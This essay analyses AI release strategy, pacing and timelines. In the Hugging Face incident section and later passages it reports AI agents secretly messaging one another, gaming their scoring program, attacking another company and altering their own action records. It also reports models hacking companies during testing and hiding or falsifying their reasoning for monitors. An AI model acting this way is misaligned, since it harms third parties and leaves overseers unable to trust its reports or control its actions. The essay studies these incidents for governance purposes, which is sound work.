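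A company also can't study how criminals misuse its models unless criminals have access to them, and hired testers may not think of the same tricks. When Amodei listed misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism among AI's serious risks in September 2026, he linked to a threat intelligence report that Anthropic had published that month. However, a company learns from criminal misuse only after somebody has tried to do harm, which may be acceptable for phishing but not for biological weapons.

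### The Hugging Face incident

The failure that most alarmed AI companies in 2026 was the attack on Hugging Face. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype "not intended for release," according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill in July. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. They organised large projects to fool the program that scored them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face,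 apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

The agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, because they wrongly believed the scoring program would read them. METR found alterations, all small, in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated.

Chatbot users would probably never have triggered this behaviour. It involved many agents working for days on tasks they couldn't complete honestly, with fewer safeguards than a public product has. Internal testing can therefore expose failures that ordinary use doesn't, even before a company has sold anything.

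But OpenAI was slow to notice the failure. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, reports that agents had been passing notes to one another for months beforehand, and that OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what they were doing during the attack. Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and the public learned only later that the agents were OpenAI's. A company learns nothing from a failure in its records until somebody finds it. METR's team had about 1,300 extremely long records to study, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it said were often unreliable. When a public product fails, the people it affects can complain.

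Similarly, Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during testing, according to Gioino. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. This would help companies learn more from internal use.

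In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If models get better at hiding what they do, both users and company staff will see fewer failures, even if the models fail as often as before.

### Time to adapt

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that after the attack, Altman said on a podcast that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels." For computer security, limited access works better than public release because it gives defenders a head start on attackers. Anthropic tried to provide that head start by initially offering its Mythos-class models only to partners that protect computer systems.

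Companies learn less from limited access about how AI will affect schools and employers. The economist Joshua Gans gives the example of AI in education. A laboratory study may find that AI makes students harder to assess, which might demotivate them. It can't show how teaching will change over several years, or whether personalised lessons will make up for any lost motivation.

Politicians may need less direct experience. Axios reported growing support for a slowdown within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, though the public had never had access to the model behind it. Demonstrations can also inform people. When an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, everyone could see how good AI had become at mathematics. But a company chooses its own demonstrations and will tend to pick impressive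 results over embarrassing ones. If nobody outside the company can use the model, the public will hear about its faults only when the company discloses them or an outsider gets hurt.

### Scrutiny by outsiders

Anyone can test a public model without the company's invitation, publish the results and let others repeat the test. But these tests, like other tests of a finished product, would have missed the Hugging Face incident.

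METR's investigators saw far more. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received more than a thousand unredacted records. But OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report and limited them to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it. METR also discloses that it knew the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some judgment calls about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions.

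A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes, and thought the law might have to require this after serious incidents. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covers what OpenAI still hadn't disclosed after all the reports were out.

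Investigators with a legal right to a company's records would learn more about dangerous internal behaviour than the public can by using a product. When investigators lack that right, public release has an advantage because the company can't choose who examines its model or edit what they write.

### Economic models of learning

Economists studying new technologies in general have asked whether society should adopt a promising but possibly dangerous one quickly, to find out what it does, or slowly, until people know more. Their answers depend mainly on how they assume people learn.

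Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some sectors won't be able to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one. Let $\mu$ be the probability that a disaster is coming, and $\lambda$ the rate at which it would arrive if so. Then

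$$\frac{d\mu}{dt}=-\lambda\mu(1-\mu)$$

This equation doesn't include the number of sectors using the technology, so people learn just as much by waiting as by using the technology. Waiting also does no irreversible damage. The best policy is therefore to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least harm, and speed up once people are fairly sure the technology is safe.

Adoption can be very slow in this model. One example assumes a 20% initial chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average, and assumes that half the sectors using the technology couldn't switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance is still about 8%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%. It should take longer, almost 60 years, if the technology raises growth to 3.8%, because a more capable technology also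 does more damage when it goes wrong.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and considers the opposite assumption, that only real use reveals harm. His model has two periods. AI brings a benefit $b$ per period and may also cause a larger harm $d$. If it is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. When regulators can reverse adoption, they should adopt AI fully if the probability of harm is at most

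$$\frac{(1+\delta)b}{d+\delta b}$$

where $\delta$ is how much the second period counts relative to the first. (The 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own payoffs give a plus.)

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, there is a 35% chance that it also does harm of 3 in each period, and both periods count equally. Regulators who can't learn anything should reject AI, because they expect to lose 0.05 in each period. If they can learn from use, they should adopt it everywhere. They still expect to lose 0.05 in the first period, but then they know whether AI is harmful and can stop if it is. There is a 65% chance that it isn't, in which case they gain 1 in the second period. Overall they expect to gain 0.60.

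If regulators couldn't reverse adoption, they should begin with slightly less than half the economy. With lab learning, they should adopt nothing in the first period and wait for the results. Gans compares each case with that of regulators who can't learn:

| How regulators learn | Adoption is reversible | Irreversible, and they expect more benefit than harm | Irreversible, and they expect more harm than benefit |
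|---|---|---|---|
| From real use | Adopt faster | Adopt more slowly | Adopt faster, if good news could change their minds |
| From laboratory tests | No change | Adopt more slowly | No change |

So Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mainly because he assumes that knowledge of harm depends on use, while they assume it arrives with time. They chose their assumption mostly for simplicity and concede that early adoption may help people learn. Gans is mostly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, rather than human extinction. In an opinion piece, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he also recommends small-scale experiments to find harms while people can still limit the damage.

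*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines two kinds of learning. A company can learn by scaling up a technology, which risks irreversible harm, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. Some side effects may appear only when a technology is both widespread and old. The company may also know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others.

The regulator's best protection is provably an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company can scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. The company can still go slower. If it does, that is probably good for society, because a company willing to take more risk than society would like has found a reason for caution. Among the policies with the best worst-case result, this is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. The proof doesn't establish how high the limit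 should be.

This model gives only limited support to public release, because "scaling up" can mean developing a stronger AI system as well as deploying it, so a company could learn by doing without any customers. Koh and Sanguanmoo also wrote in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack, that powerful AI systems had not caused significant harm and that the 2023 calls for a pause seemed premature in hindsight.

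The GPT-4o update fits Gans's reversible case well, since real use revealed the fault and OpenAI undid the update in about a day. A model that helps someone start a pandemic would be closer to the irreversible cases. The Hugging Face attack doesn't fit either version of learning in Gans's paper, because OpenAI's test harmed another company, while the laboratory tests in the paper take time but can't hurt anyone.

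In the models of Gans and of Acemoglu and Lensman, regulators also become more confident with each period that passes without visible harm. That is reasonable for a technology that can't hide its faults, but the agents in OpenAI's test tried to alter their records. If a model can conceal misbehaviour, a year without visible harm is much weaker evidence of safety, whether the model was released to customers or used only in a laboratory.

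### Keeping the strongest models inside

By late 2026, AI companies were debating whether to release their strongest models at all. According to more than two dozen sources who spoke to Mills (2026) for *AI employees sound alarm*, Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some people proposed keeping future frontier models for internal use, while others thought the companies should stop training new ones entirely. Another proposal was to keep the strongest models internal but sell products for particular fields, such as science, mathematics and business.

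Selling narrower products would limit misuse and still give some people the benefits. A service that only checks mathematical proofs, for example, would be of little use to a criminal. But unlike AlphaFold, it would run on a general model, which the company would still have to control. The company would also learn little about how people would use the full model.

The sources' main worry, however, was control. They told Mills that some of the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write a deceptive version of it for the people monitoring them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models.

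Companies don't always protect themselves from internal models as carefully as they protect the public from released ones. In September, GovAI researcher Alan Chan warned that internal models have often not had much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed," Gioino reports. OpenAI's test before the Hugging Face attack was one example. Anthropic said its models were also running without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies.

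Testers may need to switch off a model's refusals to measure its full abilities, but they have less reason to switch off monitoring of what it does. Chan also thinks the test results companies publish before a release may not represent how they have used the model.

A planned release forces a company to finish its safeguards before the release date. If companies stopped releasing their strongest models, they might put less work into safeguards, unless they or the law required similar protection for internal use. Keeping models internal could then protect the public from criminals who would misuse them, while increasing the danger to everyone from the models themselves.

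If companies stopped training stronger models, they would avoid both dangers from models that don't exist yet, but researchers could learn nothing from those models. The sources disagreed about whether stopping was necessary. Some thought researchers could solve the control problem, while others weren't convinced.

### Anthropic's pause on general release

On November 30, six days after Mills's article, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company plans to maintain the pause until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei also said the company would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research.

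Anthropic therefore restricts release much more strictly than internal use. That makes sense if misuse is the most urgent danger, because filters guard against misuse by customers. This approach does less to protect against a model that might deceive Anthropic's own staff. Two weeks may be enough to find obvious faults, but the agents at OpenAI passed notes for months before the Hugging Face attack.

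The pause may not cost Anthropic much. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was facing growing criticism from people in AI safety, and that its shares rose on news of the pause. One day's share price is weak evidence, but it suggests investors didn't expect a lasting loss of sales.

The pause also lets Anthropic measure how much it learns from release. Its staff could list every fault they find while the model is internal, then compare the list with the faults that customers report after release. If customers mostly report faults already on the list, wide release adds little knowledge. If they report many serious new ones, advocates of iterative deployment would have stronger evidence than the GPT-4o update. METR's embedded evaluators could check that Anthropic doesn't add to the list after release.

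### The cost of withholding

People may die waiting for cures that a withheld model could have helped to find. Amodei wrote in September that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. The chance of preventing such deaths is a strong reason to give medical researchers powerful models, but a weaker reason to release them to everyone, because a company could give hospitals and universities supervised access while still withholding the model from the public.

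Limited access would still lose some benefits. Companies would invite famous laboratories, but not the nurse or small business owner with an idea that nobody at the company has had. The loss is probably small if a company withholds a model for a few months while it improves its filters. It would be much larger if companies never released their frontier models, because the gap between what AI can do and what most people can do with it would keep growing.

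Never releasing the strongest models would also concentrate power. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was unclear whether society was mature enough to wield it. If companies keep these models to themselves, a few of them will hold much of that power instead. Their staff could find security flaws or make scientific discoveries that nobody else can, and use each model to build a better one. Companies that sold only narrow products would also decide which professions got to use advanced AI.

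Public release reduces this concentration but doesn't end it, because companies usually have a newer model in internal use and far more compute than their customers. But it lets outsiders judge for themselves what AI can do. Without it, they would depend on what companies tell them. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) points out that companies have little incentive to report their beliefs truthfully when they disagree with regulators about how far to develop a technology. A company could exaggerate the danger of release to keep a profitable advantage, or play down the danger of internal use to avoid new rules. To detect either, regulators would need their own access to the unreleased models.

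## What short timelines imply for each strategy

How long a company should withhold or keep testing a model depends partly on how soon much stronger models will arrive. People with short timelines think AI that can do most expert work is only a few years away, so little time remains to make it safe. Some therefore want safety researchers to join the frontier companies, because nobody has time to build an alternative. Others want those companies to stop selling products or improving their models, because both activities bring the danger closer.

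Anthropic favours combining safety research with deployment. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes the company as calling its strategy "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI "is coming regardless," it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier. This argument depends less on how soon powerful AI arrives than on whether Anthropic affects the timing. If it doesn't, Anthropic loses no time by helping to build powerful AI carefully, but if its products and research speed up AI's arrival, they reduce the time left for safety research.

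### Why OpenAI thought sooner could be safer

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI treated the date of AGI and the speed of the takeoff as separate questions. It wrote that many people at the company considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest combination, because a slow takeoff leaves more time to solve safety problems by experiment. They thought an early AGI made a slow takeoff more likely, because there would be less unused compute by then.

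Suppose the total computing power of the world's AI chips triples every year, and every company stops training new models for three years. When training resumes, companies have 27 times as much compute as before. They could make an advance in one step that would otherwise have taken three years, and nobody would have experience with the models in between. The unused capacity is called a compute overhang.

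Scott Alexander, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, guessed at a similar argument about training methods. If researchers make the easy discoveries early, further progress depends on chips, which are expensive and hard to buy in secret. Otherwise, a slightly superhuman AI could make those discoveries and improve very suddenly using the chips it already has.

Products help pay for chips, which weakens the compute argument. OpenAI would hardly have committed $50 billion to compute for 2026 if ChatGPT had failed. Selling AI early uses up the existing overhang but also attracts the money to build the next one. The argument works better against a pause in training that lets sales continue, because customers would keep paying for chips that nobody was using to train stronger models.

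### Being ahead at the end

Alexander also described an argument about when a careful company should use a two-year lead over careless rivals. If it slows down now, its safety researchers get two extra years with weak models. If it waits until just before AI becomes dangerous, they get two extra years with the models that matter most. On this argument, the company should go as fast as it can today and slow down when AI is about to become dangerous.

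This requires a lead that lasts. Alexander doubted in 2023 that anyone could keep one, since several companies had matched OpenAI's language models within months. Events since then support him. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). That gives the leader some months to spend on safety, but far less than two years.

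A commenter on that post defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone by supposing that things go well with 80% probability if Anthropic builds powerful AI, but only 60% if a rival does. In that case, Anthropic would make the world less safe by stopping. The arithmetic is right, but every company can believe it is the safer one. Two companies that both believe this will race, even if both would be better off slowing down together.

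### Letting AI do the safety research

If AI makes safety researchers ten times as fast, they can do ten years of work in the last year before superintelligence. Most safety research would then happen near the end, inside the companies that have the strongest models and enough chips to run them. Outsiders couldn't take part unless a company gave them access.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects a burst of this kind. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that once researchers have an AGI, they can study it in confinement and use its help, whereas before they could only study its weaker predecessors. In his model, he assumes very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, then a slowdown as the tractable problems run out. Nobody has any data on these durations.

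The same AI also speeds up capability research, perhaps more than safety research, because researchers can often score capability experiments automatically but have no such score for whether a model would betray its users in a situation nobody has tested. When Anthropic's agents outperformed human safety researchers in April, they were working on a problem with a clear score, which people had chosen for them.

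AI might also do safety research dishonestly. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) warn of a point at which models could sabotage research and align the next model to themselves. They write for the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters are among the strongest critics of relying on AI for alignment. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the group says it doesn't think people are a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even allowing for the companies' "nebulous plans" to speed up safety research with AI.

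### Why others would stop selling or building

Critics say early AI products "burn timeline," Alexander's phrase for shortening the time left for alignment research before superintelligence. In 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected superintelligence around 2043. By early 2023, after ChatGPT, they expected it in 2031, which reduced the forecast time for alignment research from about twenty years to eight.

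Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted. ChatGPT may have brought superintelligence closer, but it also showed people how close it already was, and a change in a forecast reflects both. Participants in the RLHF debate who put ChatGPT's effect at a few weeks were estimating only how much closer it brought superintelligence. Nobody knows the true figure, but it's hard to find anyone who thinks ChatGPT slowed AI down.

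Short timelines also leave little time to correct a strategy that fails. OpenAI promised compute to its Superalignment team, and the public didn't learn until about ten months later that the team hadn't received what was promised. If powerful AI is twenty years away, outsiders have time to learn from such a failure and move the research elsewhere, but if it's two years away, almost half the time is gone before they know anything is wrong.

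But separate organisations need time too. LawZero has to show that its method works on a small scale before it can raise the money to scale it up, and FutureSearch expects Safe Superintelligence to match the best models only around June 2030. Anyone who expects powerful AI in 2028 has to rely mostly on organisations that already exist.

Very short timelines might be a reason to postpone beneficial deployment. If aligned superintelligence is about to arrive, it will be far better than today's models at curing diseases and solving other problems, so people should work only on alignment until then. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses this view as an objection to its own case for preparing more broadly. But some work can't wait. Hospitals need protection from AI cyberattacks before the attacks begin, and a cure found in 2029 won't help people who die next year.

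### How much time is left

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed evidence on timing, although Anthropic redacted much of it. The published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

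Other reasonable ways to analyse the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the figure falls to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against the expectation that a chip shortage would keep the takeoff slow.

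Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, tried to work out how much AI must be helping. Her reasoning in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, has three steps:

- Capabilities grow because companies use more training compute and because they find better methods. Suppose compute used to provide 40% of the growth and methods 60%. If total growth doubles while compute grows as before, methods must provide 160, or about 2.7 times as much. Cotra's own range is roughly 2 to 3.
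- Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two are about equally important, researchers must work four times as fast to double the rate of discovery. A rate of 2 to 3 times requires a speed-up of 4 to 9 times.
- Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to sustain the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that researchers now need a speed-up of about 10 times.

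Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from using the company's internal models, up from a median of four times in March. Cotra concludes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. Her calculation also partly supports OpenAI's compute argument, because it implies that a tenfold gain in research labour only doubles progress if compute keeps growing at its old rate.

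Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, which Cotra thinks the company has already crossed. In its amended stock market filing of November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based more on what it expected from future models than on what it had observed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

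Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters," people with excellent forecasting records, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median answers of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming it happens this century.

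These dates contradict METR's estimate less than they seem to. "Every occupation" includes jobs in which nobody can specify a good result, whereas METR measured progress on well-specified tasks. The institute also polled its panel in April and May, before the summer when Amodei says progress sped up drastically. That isn't enough to dismiss the panel's view as out of date, because doubling the speed of progress on tests doesn't show how much the tests differ from ordinary expert work. A company has to choose its strategy without knowing whether it has two years or twenty.

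### Amodei's change of mind

Earlier in 2026, Amodei ended *The Adolescence of Technology* with the words "We have no time to lose." The mathematician Olle Häggström criticised him for insisting that companies had to keep advancing capabilities despite the dangers he had just described (Häggström, *Full speed ahead!*). In September, Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, but he still wanted the same company to do safety research and sell products.

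Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He thought a more capable swarm with the same flaws could do catastrophic damage, and worried that within 6 to 12 months one might take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

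He doesn't think he should have called for this in 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a pause. Researchers could have learned little about the dangers from extra time with the models of 2023, which couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. They can learn far more from current models, so he believes that even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

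Not all alignment researchers agreed at the time. Those Alexander spoke to in early 2023 said they already had enough work to do on existing models. They expected to do better work with stronger ones, but wanted to understand the current generation before the next arrived. A slower start would also have given governments more time to prepare, which they could do without a capable model. Amodei's argument is more convincing on the narrower point that researchers learn more in a month today than they did then.

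His plan has three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who can check whether it keeps its promises to slow down. Anthropic has done this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some agreements between competitors are legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
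3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

In November, Amodei also proposed a law against full recursive self-improvement. It would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could extend the wait.

### What the delays buy

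Anthropic has begun to slow down on its own. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses new frontier models for capability research.

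The AI Futures Project estimated how much each measure would postpone more dangerous AI. The figures below are medians of very wide ranges.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay, while other research continues | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait for every new model throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
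| A 60- to 90-day wait for every improved model, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, for the same two milestones |

The 14-day wait sets the company back more than the six-week delay because the wait recurs. Each model helps build the next, so the company loses a little time with every generation. During a single pretraining delay, researchers can keep testing ideas and improving existing models. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low, but still considers the delay less important than the wait.

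Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. He and the forecasters may both be right, because they are measuring different things. A company can lose six weeks of its commercial lead with little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. But Anthropic wanted the time for security and alignment, and six weeks of that work is worth more than three days if it prevents the theft of the next model or makes the model better aligned.

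A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had announced a delay after finishing a round of pretraining, when it was about to use its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another thought an employee would expose such a trick. METR's staff could settle the question by comparing the company's compute records with its schedule from before the announcement.

### The case for a pause

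More than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. The AI Futures Project wants to go further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible. The pause would buy time and show China that the United States was serious, and the two countries could then negotiate a long slowdown. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

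Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable." He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, doesn't want to give up its benefits, and thinks companies can build it safely. American companies lead China by 6 to 12 months, so they couldn't stop for years by themselves. Lifland agrees that they couldn't, but he thinks safety requires many years of slowdown, so he centres his plan on an international agreement, which Amodei rarely mentions.

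China might also take longer to gain a lead than Amodei fears. Lifland and colleagues argue that a slowdown in America would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse methods to steal. They also suggest making companies wait much longer, perhaps nine months after a model finishes training, before using it for AI research. Mowshowitz thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, whatever one thinks of a full pause.

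### Pachocki's shared limits

OpenAI's chief scientist wants companies to agree on how capable their models may become. On November 22, Jakub Pachocki proposed common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th of $N$ pieces of text before seeing it, the usual definition is

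$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations. OpenAI published scores that fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its newest models. These scores must be on another scale, because perplexity as usually defined can't go below 1. With each drop, the models gained new abilities, from fluent conversation to expert hacking and, most recently, results on open mathematical problems.

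Companies would promise not to cross a limit until they understood what their models were doing and had better ways to monitor them. A shared limit would remove the main excuse for racing, since each company that stopped would know its rivals had to stop too. But Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be or when it should apply. Altman called the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in a while," but that praise doesn't commit OpenAI to a specific limit.

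A company can measure perplexity during pretraining, before anyone uses the model, but perplexity misses much of what models learn later through reinforcement learning. This is presumably why Pachocki wants other measurements as well. A limit also gives companies a new reason to cheat. They usually want a model to look as capable as possible, but under a limit they would want it to look weaker. It's easy to make a model do worse on a test, so evaluators would have to run the measurements themselves.

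### The cost of waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom argues that aligned superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths, and that anyone who delays it therefore has to count those deaths as a harm of the delay. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering a dangerous operation.

His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If $x$ is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, building it increases life expectancy when

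$$(1-x)\times 1400>40$$

which holds for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

The more useful question is how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let $p$ be the current risk of catastrophe, $m_0$ the yearly death rate without superintelligence and $m_1$ the death rate with it. Leaving aside quality of life and any preference for the near future, Bostrom's assumptions imply that people should keep waiting while the risk falls each year by more than

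$$m_0(1-p)-m_1$$

With Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400 and a risk of 20%, waiting saves lives only if the risk falls by more than about 1.9 percentage points a year. Suppose Amodei is right that two years of work could greatly reduce the risk, say from 20% to 10%. The risk then falls by five points a year, and waiting saves lives even after counting everyone who dies during the delay. If the risk stays near 20% whatever researchers do, waiting leads to more deaths. The result therefore depends on what people would do with the extra time, which is Amodei's question.

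When Bostrom lets the rate of safety progress vary over time, the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then delay its release for some months or a few years while researchers study it. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth." It resembles the straight shot more than iterative deployment, because most of the safety work happens after the company has built the powerful system but before the public can use it. It also requires the company to hold the system back when the temptation to release it is strongest and rivals are a few months behind.

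Häggström rejects the whole calculation because it counts only people alive now. He cares about future generations, who would never exist if superintelligence killed everyone. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept a large risk of extinction for the chance to live 1,000 years. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, but Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

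Bostrom said he was leaving future generations for later work, and he wrote in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach. In 2003 he showed that if future people count equally, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely. Most of the disagreement about how long to wait is therefore about whose lives count and how fast safety research is progressing, and a company's sales don't help answer either question.

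Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or into military programmes, and chips and methods that accumulate during the pause might cause a sudden leap afterwards. If a pause comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse to pause again when they need to. This last danger is greatest if the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is right about the dates.

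### Two years or twenty

In the table, "arrival" means AI that can do most expert work. If arrival is two years away, a strategy has to work with the organisations, models and staff that exist today. If it is twenty years away, it matters more whether an organisation can keep its purpose for that long and whether its products make arrival come sooner. Pacing helps every strategy in the two-year case by making that case more like the twenty-year one.

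| Strategy | Arrival in about two years | Arrival in about twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Release models to learn from them (OpenAI) | Weak. Few rounds of release remain, laws and schools can't adapt in time, and the most dangerous failures may appear inside the company first. | Strong. Each release can inform the next, and society has time to adjust, though revenue from products may bring the date forward. |
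| Compete on safety (Anthropic) | Strong on access, because its safety researchers already have frontier models and chips. Weak on influence, because rivals have little time to copy expensive practices. | Mixed. Good practices can spread and become law, but the company also speeds up the field and faces two decades of commercial pressure. |
| Solve safety before selling products (Safe Superintelligence) | Weak. The company will probably be too late, and if it isn't, the world gets almost no warning. | Plausible. Researchers can work on slow, basic problems without launch dates, if investors are patient enough. |
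| Do safety research outside frontier companies (LawZero) | Weak for new kinds of AI, which need more time and money. Embedded evaluators can help at once, if companies give them access. | Strong. Outsiders can develop and test alternatives, train researchers and find funding before anyone needs the results. |

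## Whether customers or capability research should give up compute for safety

A company that slows down its capability research can use the freed chips to expand both safety research and deployment. If it takes the extra compute for safety from customers instead, safety research and deployment compete for the same chips.

### Current and proposed shares

Companies have published very little about how they divide their compute. Anthropic gave some figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). Safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Gan notes that the estimate relied on best-effort labels for a single week.

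Anthropic added that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the 6% share doesn't measure its total effort on safety (IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026)). But that figure is a share of research compute only. If research takes about 70% of Anthropic's chips, safety gets about 4% of the total.

The 70% is a guess based on the company's accounts. Gan reports, based on Anthropic's stock market filing, that paying customers accounted for at most 38% of the company's compute spending in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users. He also cites estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024, and about half in 2025.

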